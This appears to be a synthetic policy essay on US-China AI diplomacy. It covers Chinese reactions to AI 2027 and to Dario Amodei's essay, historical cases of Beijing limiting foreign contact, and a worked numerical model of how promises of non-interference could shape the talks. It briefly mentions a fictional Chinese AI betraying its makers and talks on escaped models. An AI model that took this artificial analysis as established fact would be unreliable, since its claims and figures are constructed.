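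Writers with smaller audiences were bolder. One called his summary science fiction, described China's theft of an American model, and even wrote about Taiwan. Two weeks later, the summary had 24 views. A blogger who may live outside China wrote about the Chinese AI that betrays its makers, but left out the slowdown ending. Judging by the study's descriptions, none of the nine retold the fall of the Party.

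Yet the original website, with the coup in it, remained accessible in China without a VPN, the usual tool for getting round the country's internet controls. The study suggests that the censors did not bother with it because few people were paying attention, and that Chinese writers probably censored themselves to protect their accounts. The censors' inaction fits 2013 research by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, which found that Chinese censors cared more about posts that could bring people onto the streets than about criticism of the government. A long English text about imaginary protests five years away was unlikely to do that.

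Chinese writers cut the dangerous passages without an obvious order to do so, which suggests that they recognized the danger. The open website suggests that the censors did not consider the scenario urgent. Neither is much evidence about the officials who handle AI diplomacy. These officials can read English, and Chinese agencies still compile internal reports on foreign writing, as they did when Mao read Dulles.

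The liveliest reaction was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the forecast had more than 155,000 views. Several contributors dismissed it as half science fiction or as an attempt to influence American policy. Many complained that it cast China as the villain, and some objected to its treatment of chip controls. The study reports complaints about bias and containment but none about a plot to bring down the Party, though contributors had reason to avoid discussing the coup on a Chinese website.

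### Chinese replies to Amodei and Anthropic

State newspapers answered Amodei's September essay within days. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The newspaper accused him of trying to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". It added that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

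*China Daily*, the main state newspaper in English, treated the essay more as a business manoeuvre. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes it as saying the essay was meant "to blunt China's AI advance", to win favourable policy at home and to keep investors excited about American AI. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported the cooperation that Amodei proposed. The newspaper compared it to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

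In these quoted passages, neither newspaper accused Amodei of trying to bring down the Party. They criticized his request for tighter chip controls, which named China and could harm it immediately, rather than his vague hope for a renaissance of democracy, which named no country.

Chinese experts had made similar complaints in June. People's Daily Online (2026) interviewed several about what it called a new version of the "China threat" story, and mentioned Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies had taken its data illegally. One expert, Li Yan, works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. She probably had more professional reason than the others to look for subversion, but she said that Americans were exaggerating the danger of Chinese AI to justify containment and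 gather allies around China.

Chen Qi of Tsinghua University told People's Daily Online that AI is bound up with social values and "inherently politically sensitive", and that the two countries' concerns were understandable given their different political systems. He recommended starting with cooperation in "non-sensitive areas" and expanding from there. He wanted the talks to succeed, and he did not blame American hopes for political change in China for the need to keep them narrow.

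Three articles in state media are a small sample. Editors also have a reason to avoid the subject of subversion, because they would have to print the idea that AI could help Chinese dissidents in order to rebut it. The Party sometimes accepts this, as when state media answered Pompeo point by point in 2020, but he was Secretary of State and far harder to ignore.

In the same commentary that attacked Amodei, *China Daily* supported the planned AI safety dialogue between the two governments. The dialogue began less than two weeks after his essay appeared.

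### Does Beijing think the laboratories speak for Washington?

*Global Times* accused Amodei of defending "Washington's monopolistic hegemony", as if he were speaking for the government. *China Daily* was less consistent, because it presented the essay partly as a response to regulatory pressure from Washington, which implies that the companies and the government have different interests. Westerners make the same mistake about China. Alberto, for example, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi himself, when it came from a newspaper editorial.

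The US government showed that Amodei did not speak for it on slowing down. The Straits Times reports that Trump dismissed the idea on 14 September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Anyone in Beijing who had mistaken the essay for American policy could have learned otherwise within two days. But Trump also wanted to stay ahead of China, and his administration tightened the chip rules that November. Amodei's writing on containment agreed with what Washington was already doing, so Beijing had good reason to take it seriously. His writing on helping dissidents had much less official support, and the administration rejected imposing democracy on other countries in its own strategy.

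Beijing can also attribute much of Anthropic's writing to self-interest, because chip controls and action against distillation would hurt the company's Chinese competitors. Anyone who already believes that Anthropic is protecting its market will see its essays as weak evidence of American plans for the Party.

Private writing should matter more as its writers get closer to the negotiations. Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*. Shultz (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Altman was reportedly going to the state dinner for Xi in September, and that Amodei had just told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". If American officials rely on the laboratories for advice about what to ask of China, a laboratory head's essay becomes a better guide to the American position. It is still better evidence of what Washington might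 request on chips or model testing than of whether Washington wants to overthrow the Party.

The companies' own intentions may matter even when their government does not share them. American laboratories know most about testing advanced models, so they would probably help to design any tests the two governments agreed on. Suppose Anthropic wrote software that had to run inside a Chinese data centre. China's security services would want to know who made it, and would find that Anthropic's chief executive wants spies to weaken autocracies from within. A laboratory also makes tools that might help bring about change in China, which Dulles could only hope for. Beijing might refuse the software even if Trump truthfully said that he had no such aim.

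Some of Amodei's critics think his language already makes cooperation harder. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being labelled "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". But the study he cites found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against a common threat. It is therefore better evidence about opinion in Western countries than about Beijing. The new dialogue had also begun by the day the newspaper printed his letter.

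*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related criticism that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. Calls for an American lead could therefore feed a race even if nobody in Washington cared who governed China.

These texts have probably had little effect on how China's leaders see the US government, which they can judge by its chip rules and its president. The texts might have more effect on technical details. An official could cite *AI 2027* to argue against American-designed verification chips, or Amodei's remark about intelligence services to argue against tests written by Anthropic. The Chinese replies quoted here contain neither argument, and by the end of November 2026 the two governments had not announced any agreement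 on shared chips or tests that would have given officials a reason to make those arguments.

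## When Beijing joined, narrowed or refused, and whether reassurance could help

Beijing has worked with Americans who openly hoped to change China's political system and has shut out others who never mentioned the subject. The table compares six cases, from trade in the 1990s to the government talks on AI. Its entries are rough judgements, and another reader might rate the contact or the gains slightly higher or lower.

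| Case | Openly stated aim of changing China | Contact with Chinese society | What China gained | What Beijing did | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and WTO entry, 1989–2001 | Yes, from the president | Wide: jobs, goods, the internet | Very large: markets, investment, technology | Joined, but kept foreigners out of news and publishing | Nobody |
| Peace Corps, 1988–2020 | Yes, from some politicians | Close but small: students in class | Modest: English teachers | Postponed it, then accepted it and limited contact outside class | Washington |
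| Foreign NGOs, 1988–2020 | Yes from democracy groups, rarely from others | Close: lawyers, activists, villagers | Money and skills, mostly from charities | Put them under police supervision, kept many charities, squeezed out rights groups | Beijing, for many rights groups |
| Nuclear scientists and AI experts, since 1988 | No | Slight: specialists Beijing approved | Technical knowledge, contacts abroad | Joined, and wanted more laboratory work than Washington allowed | Beijing broke off the laboratory exchanges after American spying accusations; expert talks continue |
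| International AI texts, 2019–2026 | No, though several endorse human rights or democracy | Slight: nothing enforceable in those it accepted | A say in the rules | Accepted six of ten, declined three, had no part in drafting the other | Does not apply |
| Government AI talks, 2024–2026 | No; Washington disclaimed it | Slight: officials only | Warning of accidents, steadier relations | Joined in 2024 and again in 2026 | Neither side formally; they lapsed for two years |

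### What best explains the outcomes

The best guide to whether Beijing narrowed a form of cooperation is whether it reached ordinary Chinese people. Trade, volunteers and NGOs all did, and each time Beijing restricted the part most likely to carry political ideas. It had less need to restrict scientific cooperation, AI texts and official talks, because it could choose the participants or interpret the wording itself. How much Beijing stood to gain helps explain whether it took part at all. It accepted considerable political risk to join the WTO, but not for a foreign grant to an independent law centre.

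How openly foreigners stated their aim of changing China is a poorer guide to Beijing's response. Clinton's speech stated that aim most openly, yet the largest agreement came after it, while lawyers' groups that spoke only of legal reform lost their place in China.

None of the six cases, however, combines an open hope of changing China with limited contact. Americans tend to predict political change when a programme reaches many Chinese people, and nobody predicted it from a glossary of nuclear terms. An AI safety dialogue would involve limited contact, so if its American sponsors announced that it would help liberalize China, the six cases would be a weak guide to how Beijing would respond.

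Each of the rival explanations fits some cases better than others. If Beijing assumes Americans have hostile aims whatever they say, that would help explain why it watched both English teachers and legal reformers. But it would be harder to explain why Li Peng restricted satellite dishes within weeks of Murdoch's speech, or why Chinese officials published Biden's assurance, though they may only have wanted to hold him to it.

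Domestic politics helps explain when the Party campaigned against foreign influence, most clearly after the protests of 1989. It does less to explain which foreigners the Party admitted. Beijing showed Americans its nuclear test site in the middle of the post-1989 campaign.

Rivalry over technology and arms could explain what happened with the weapons laboratories, the military AI texts and most of the official AI talks. It cannot explain why colleges kept English teachers apart from their students, or why a women's legal aid centre had to close. This suggests that rivalry will be the main limit on AI talks between officials, and that the fear of subversion will matter more if the talks include students, independent groups or the public.

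### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the same kind of statement could narrow one set of talks without affecting another. Suppose Beijing values an agreement at B − pL, where B is the benefit, p is Beijing's estimate of the probability that the other side will use the agreement for subversion, and L is the loss if it does. Refusing is worth zero. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose narrow talks, perhaps between officials on preventing accidents, have B = 3 and L = 1. Broad talks, which might add student exchanges and public events, have B = 6 and L = 10. The narrow talks are then worth 3 − p and the broad ones 6 − 10p, so Beijing prefers the broad talks only if p is below one third.

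| p | Broad talks (L = 10) | Narrow talks (L = 1) | Beijing's choice | Narrow talks if L = 5 | Beijing's choice if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 2.8 | Broad | 2 | Broad |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Narrow | 0.5 | Broad |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | Narrow | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | −2 | 2.2 | Narrow | −1 | Refuse |

Beijing narrows the talks if a statement raises p from 0.2 to 0.5, but a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 changes nothing because Beijing had already chosen the narrow talks and still finds them worth having.

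Suppose that even narrow talks could do serious damage, for example because they require American-written software to run in Chinese data centres. If L for narrow talks is 5, Beijing refuses both kinds of talks once p exceeds 0.6. The rise from 0.6 to 0.8, which was harmless before, now makes Beijing refuse.

The rise from 0.2 to 0.5 no longer leads Beijing to narrow the talks. With these numbers, the narrow talks offer half the benefit of the broad ones for half the danger, so Beijing never strictly prefers them and wants either the broad talks or none. Narrowing helps Beijing only when it reduces the danger by a larger proportion than the benefit.

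In the example, an official could also be certain that Clinton wanted a freer China and still set p low, because a tariff agreement gave Clinton few ways to bring that about. Contact with society mainly affects L, which may be why Beijing's behaviour follows that contact more closely than it follows American statements.

### Silence, disavowal and open hope

On this reasoning, openly hoping to change China does the most harm when Beijing could decide either way. A partner that Beijing half trusts could lose broad talks over one careless speech. The same speech would matter less from a partner Beijing already distrusts, unless the talks are so technically intrusive that Beijing might refuse them altogether.

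Silence avoids that risk and might even reassure Beijing a little. Suppose 60 per cent of governments with a transformative aim would voice such an aim, as would 20 per cent of those without one. An observer who thought a government 50 per cent likely to have the aim should lower that to about 33 per cent if the government says nothing. But once governments learn that silence reassures Beijing, those with a transformative aim will keep quiet too, and Beijing will be able to infer very little from silence.

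A disavowal can widen the talks only if Beijing believes it and it lowers p far enough. If a president's promise lowered p from 0.8 to 0.5, Beijing would trust him considerably more but still choose the same narrow talks. The modest results after Biden's assurance therefore do not prove that Beijing ignored it, and the value of such promises is hard to measure from outside.

Reducing L can work even if Beijing's suspicions don't change. If the organizers of the broad talks accept limits that cut the possible loss from 10 to 4, then at p = 0.8 the broad talks are worth 2.8, compared with 2.2 for the narrow talks with L = 1. Beijing would choose the broad talks even though it still thinks subversion likely.

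Real governments do not calculate like this, and "Beijing" is many officials. A foreign ministry that wants results from a summit may give most weight to B, while a security ministry that would be held responsible for any trouble gives most weight to L. A hostile quotation strengthens the security ministry's argument.

### Why Beijing doubts American promises

*Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (Lieberthal and Wang, 2012) is the fullest joint account of how Chinese and American leaders judge each other's intentions. Kenneth Lieberthal is an American scholar of China, and Wang Jisi, of Peking University, is one of China's leading experts on the United States. Each described the thinking of his own country's leaders without editing the other's account, and they wrote the analysis together. They define "strategic distrust" as the belief that the other side will pursue its long-term goals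 at the expense of one's own core interests.

Wang wrote that Chinese belief in an American plan to sabotage the Party, which he called by its old name, "peaceful evolution", had been strong and constant since the early years of the People's Republic. Chinese elites commonly saw American talk of democracy and human rights as a tool of power politics. According to Wang, this cynicism was so widespread that nobody would openly say the Americans were sincere. When an American sincerely hopes that contact will make China freer, officials in Beijing may therefore hear a plan to keep China weak. Officials who think this way see subversion and containment as parts of the same policy, so when they complain about one, they may also mean the other.

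Lieberthal and Wang counted more than sixty regular dialogues a year between the US and Chinese governments, yet thought distrust between them was growing. This gives reason to doubt that AI talks will produce trust simply by continuing. It also suggests that the Party can hold many meetings with Americans without its officials adopting American views.

The two authors noticed a difference in approach that could hinder AI negotiations. Americans tend to think trust comes from working together on practical problems, while Chinese officials more often want to define the relationship first. An American negotiator might see a sentence about respecting each other's political systems as a distraction from testing models, while a Chinese negotiator might want to start with it. Beijing still seems to work this way. According to the Chinese readout quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as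 China’s best option to contain chip row*, the two sides promised in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

The study describes what elites believed shortly before Xi took power, and it can't be used to measure how much those beliefs affected any particular negotiation. Wang's example of climate change shows that suspicion doesn't have to prevent cooperation. He wrote that many Chinese economists and opinion leaders saw the subject as a Western conspiracy to hold back developing countries, yet China truly wanted to work with America and Europe on clean energy. Chinese officials still took a political risk if they repeated Western calls for a green economy too eagerly, and those who argue for AI safety could face the same risk.

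Lieberthal and Wang thought the two countries' political differences were unlikely to change much, so they focused their proposals on other issues. They suggested more Chinese investment in the United States, military talks on mutual restraint and a common vocabulary for cybersecurity. They did not propose that the United States promise to leave China's political system alone.

### Wang Jisi's bargain

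Nine years later, in *The Plot Against China?*, Wang (2021) did propose something close to such a promise. He argued that relations depend on both the order the Party maintains inside China and the international order the United States wants to lead. In his view, Washington should respect the Party's domestic order, and Beijing should respect the positive part America plays in the international one.

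Wang presented this partly as a return to the past. Until 2017, he wrote, the two governments had an implicit understanding that the United States "would not openly attempt to destabilize China's internal order", and China would not deliberately weaken the American-led international order. Clinton made his predictions about trade and freedom during that period. If Wang is right, Beijing could apparently tolerate an American president who hoped for change, as long as his government did not openly work to bring down the Party.

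The bargain is uneven because the two governments fear different things. Washington, as Lieberthal and Wang observed, does not worry about the survival of the American political system, so China cannot offer it the same reassurance in return. Wang instead offers respect for American leadership abroad. A contributor to ChinaFile's *How China and the U.S. Will Manage Competition for Influence* answered an earlier version of this exchange by saying that China could not project significant military power beyond East Asia anyway. On that view, Beijing was offering to refrain from something it could not yet do. China has become much stronger since, which makes its side of the bargain more valuable but also harder to rely on.

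Wang's argument is also in tension with his claims that the Party's grip on power is "unshakable" and that outside pressure is futile. If the Party fully shared that confidence, it would have little to lose from American subversion and little need for a promise. Wang was writing for American readers and may have wanted more to discourage them from applying pressure than to describe how safe the Party feels.

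A president would struggle to deliver the American half. Wang writes that Beijing does not distinguish between the White House, Congress, the media and American NGOs, and treats critics in all of them as part of one organized campaign. A president can instruct his diplomats, but he cannot stop a senator from calling for democracy in China or a newspaper from printing it. Congress can also stop him from offering cooperation. According to Lieberthal and Wang, by 2012 it had barred the executive branch from spending money on work with China in space and in some other areas of science.

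Chinese officials can easily find Americans who contradict a reassuring president. In November 2017 Michael Pillsbury, who had advised Trump's transition team, told a Senate subcommittee that Washington should be aware of "our allies inside China" who had suffered for advocating reform (Pillsbury, in *American Leadership in the Asia-Pacific, Part 4*). He wanted the government to coordinate its democracy-promotion funds with the rest of its Asian strategy. He also testified that the prospects for cooperation with China were much better than most people assumed, so officials in Beijing could quote him selectively to support either suspicion or cooperation.

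Even from opponents of subversion, a Chinese reader would learn that the idea has supporters in the American debate. The Quincy Institute's *U.S. Relations with China* argues for restraint and lists a strategy to weaken China and "undermine the PRC regime" among the alternatives it rejects.

Changes of administration make American reassurance even less credible. Trump's 2025 strategy disclaims imposing democracy, but his then Secretary of State called for change in China in 2020, and a successor could reverse the policy again. The Straits Times notes that Trump has two years left in office and that Beijing blames divisions within his administration for the latest chip rules. Xi therefore has reason to take what Trump offers now, but not to accept a lasting risk in exchange for Trump's promises.

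### Promises that cost something

A promise is more believable if making it would hurt a government that did not mean it. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), Brandon Yoder, a scholar of international relations, uses this familiar idea to explain why reassuring a rival is generally harder than threatening one. A state that threatens war can often find a signal that would hurt it only if it were bluffing, but a state that wants to show goodwill often has to make itself more vulnerable, which even an honest government may hesitate to do.

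Yoder also points out that a government may behave well only because it is constrained now, and that its promises mean less if its power is about to grow. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference after an American victory in AI has this weakness. Yoder adds that it can be hard to tell which issue explains a government's behaviour. Washington may restrict chips to hold back the Chinese army or to weaken the Party, and a government trying to weaken the Party would have good reason to say its target was the army.

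Public promises could help because a country that breaks one may lose others' trust. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested part of this idea on 1,515 American adults. Each read about an imaginary military build-up by either China or Japan, and some also read that it broke the country's earlier commitment to peace. That information lowered their trust in future Chinese promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japanese ones by only 0.16. People seem to lose more trust in a rival than in an ally after the same breach.

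If Chinese officials think in a similar way, breaking an assurance would badly hurt Washington's standing in Beijing, so Washington would have a reason to keep its word. But a careless promise could then do more harm than no promise. The experiment also tested ordinary Americans, not Chinese officials. American voters probably would not punish a president who broke a promise not to interfere in Chinese politics, and many might approve. Encouragingly, Takei found that respondents still wanted to cooperate on shared problems with a country whose promises they doubted.

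Biden also gave this assurance along with others. Quincy Institute's *Only Credible Assurances Can Stabilize U.S.-China Relations* lists the "Five Noes" as Beijing counts them, and the other four concern a new Cold War, alliances against China, Taiwan's independence and conflict with China. A new military agreement with Japan could then make Beijing doubt the promise about its political system, though the two have little to do with each other. The institute wants both governments to agree in advance on what would count as a violation. That would be easier for a promise that covered only the AI talks.

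Such a promise could be a non-interference clause in which both governments agree not to use the dialogue, or any data and software they exchange through it, to influence each other's domestic politics. They could also agree on a list of participants and an agenda that neither side may extend without the other's consent. These rules would restrict what people do in the talks, which Beijing can check more easily than what Americans hope for.

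In *Towards a Reassurance Spiral*, Freeman recommends that both countries begin with reassuring acts that require little sacrifice at home and serve their own priorities. This is compatible with the idea that only costly signals are believable, because the sacrifice has to fall on a dishonest government. A fixed agenda roughly meets that condition. An American team that only wants to discuss accidents gives up very little by accepting one, while a team that hoped to reach students or dissidents would lose the chance to do so. An American who privately hopes for democracy in China could also honestly accept a fixed agenda, but could not honestly deny having that hope.

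The agenda could still cover the model testing, human control and incident alerts that Bessent has already proposed. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 Chinese and American documents, from governments and companies, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of AI risk they tracked except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump repealed Biden's main executive order on AI, so the overlap may have shrunk.

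A fixed agenda would leave most of the rivalry in place. In May 2026 Xiao Qian asked Washington not to see every aspect of AI governance in terms of "technological containment or ideological competition" (Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*). A non-interference clause might ease her worry about ideology, but it would not get China any more chips.

The clause also wouldn't help much if Washington used chips as leverage. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* explains that pressure works only if the target believes giving in will bring relief. If Beijing thinks chip controls are meant to weaken the Party, it will expect them to remain in place whatever it agrees to on safety, so it will have little reason to give way.

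### What Washington would concede

Critics can object that Beijing would not believe a promise, and also that the promise would give away too much. Cai argues that the Party treats foreign policy as part of its effort to stay in power, and decides how friendly to be according to its needs at home. On her account, it kept politics closed from the start while taking the economic benefits of American engagement. If she is right, the Party would also accept reassurance without giving anything in return.

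Cai cites the first President Bush, who twice secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing in the months after the 1989 killings. She thinks this looked grovelling and relieved the pressure on Deng when he was isolated. She also faults engagement for dealing with China's elites instead of its people. A closed AI dialogue with an approved guest list would also deal with elites rather than the public.

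There are serious objections to a general promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs. The Party interprets "internal affairs" very broadly, and it could cite the promise whenever an American official criticized AI surveillance in Xinjiang or Congress funded software that evades censorship. By making the promise, the United States would have accepted part of the Party's description of such acts as subversion. The promise would also make it harder for American diplomats to speak up for people in prison.

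Washington would concede much less with a clause limited to the dialogue. The president could still raise human rights in other meetings, as Biden did while giving his assurance, and Congress and private groups would be as free as before. Beijing would have to accept the same limit, which has some value for Washington because it worries about Chinese influence operations. The clause might disappoint Chinese officials who want a broader guarantee, but they could benefit from it without trusting American intentions.

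How much the clause limits American officials depends on the subject of the talks. They had no plans to discuss one-party rule in talks on escaped AI models or biological weapons, so they lose almost nothing there. If the talks turned to how police use AI, or to what a chatbot may tell its users about history, the clause could rule out the most important questions.
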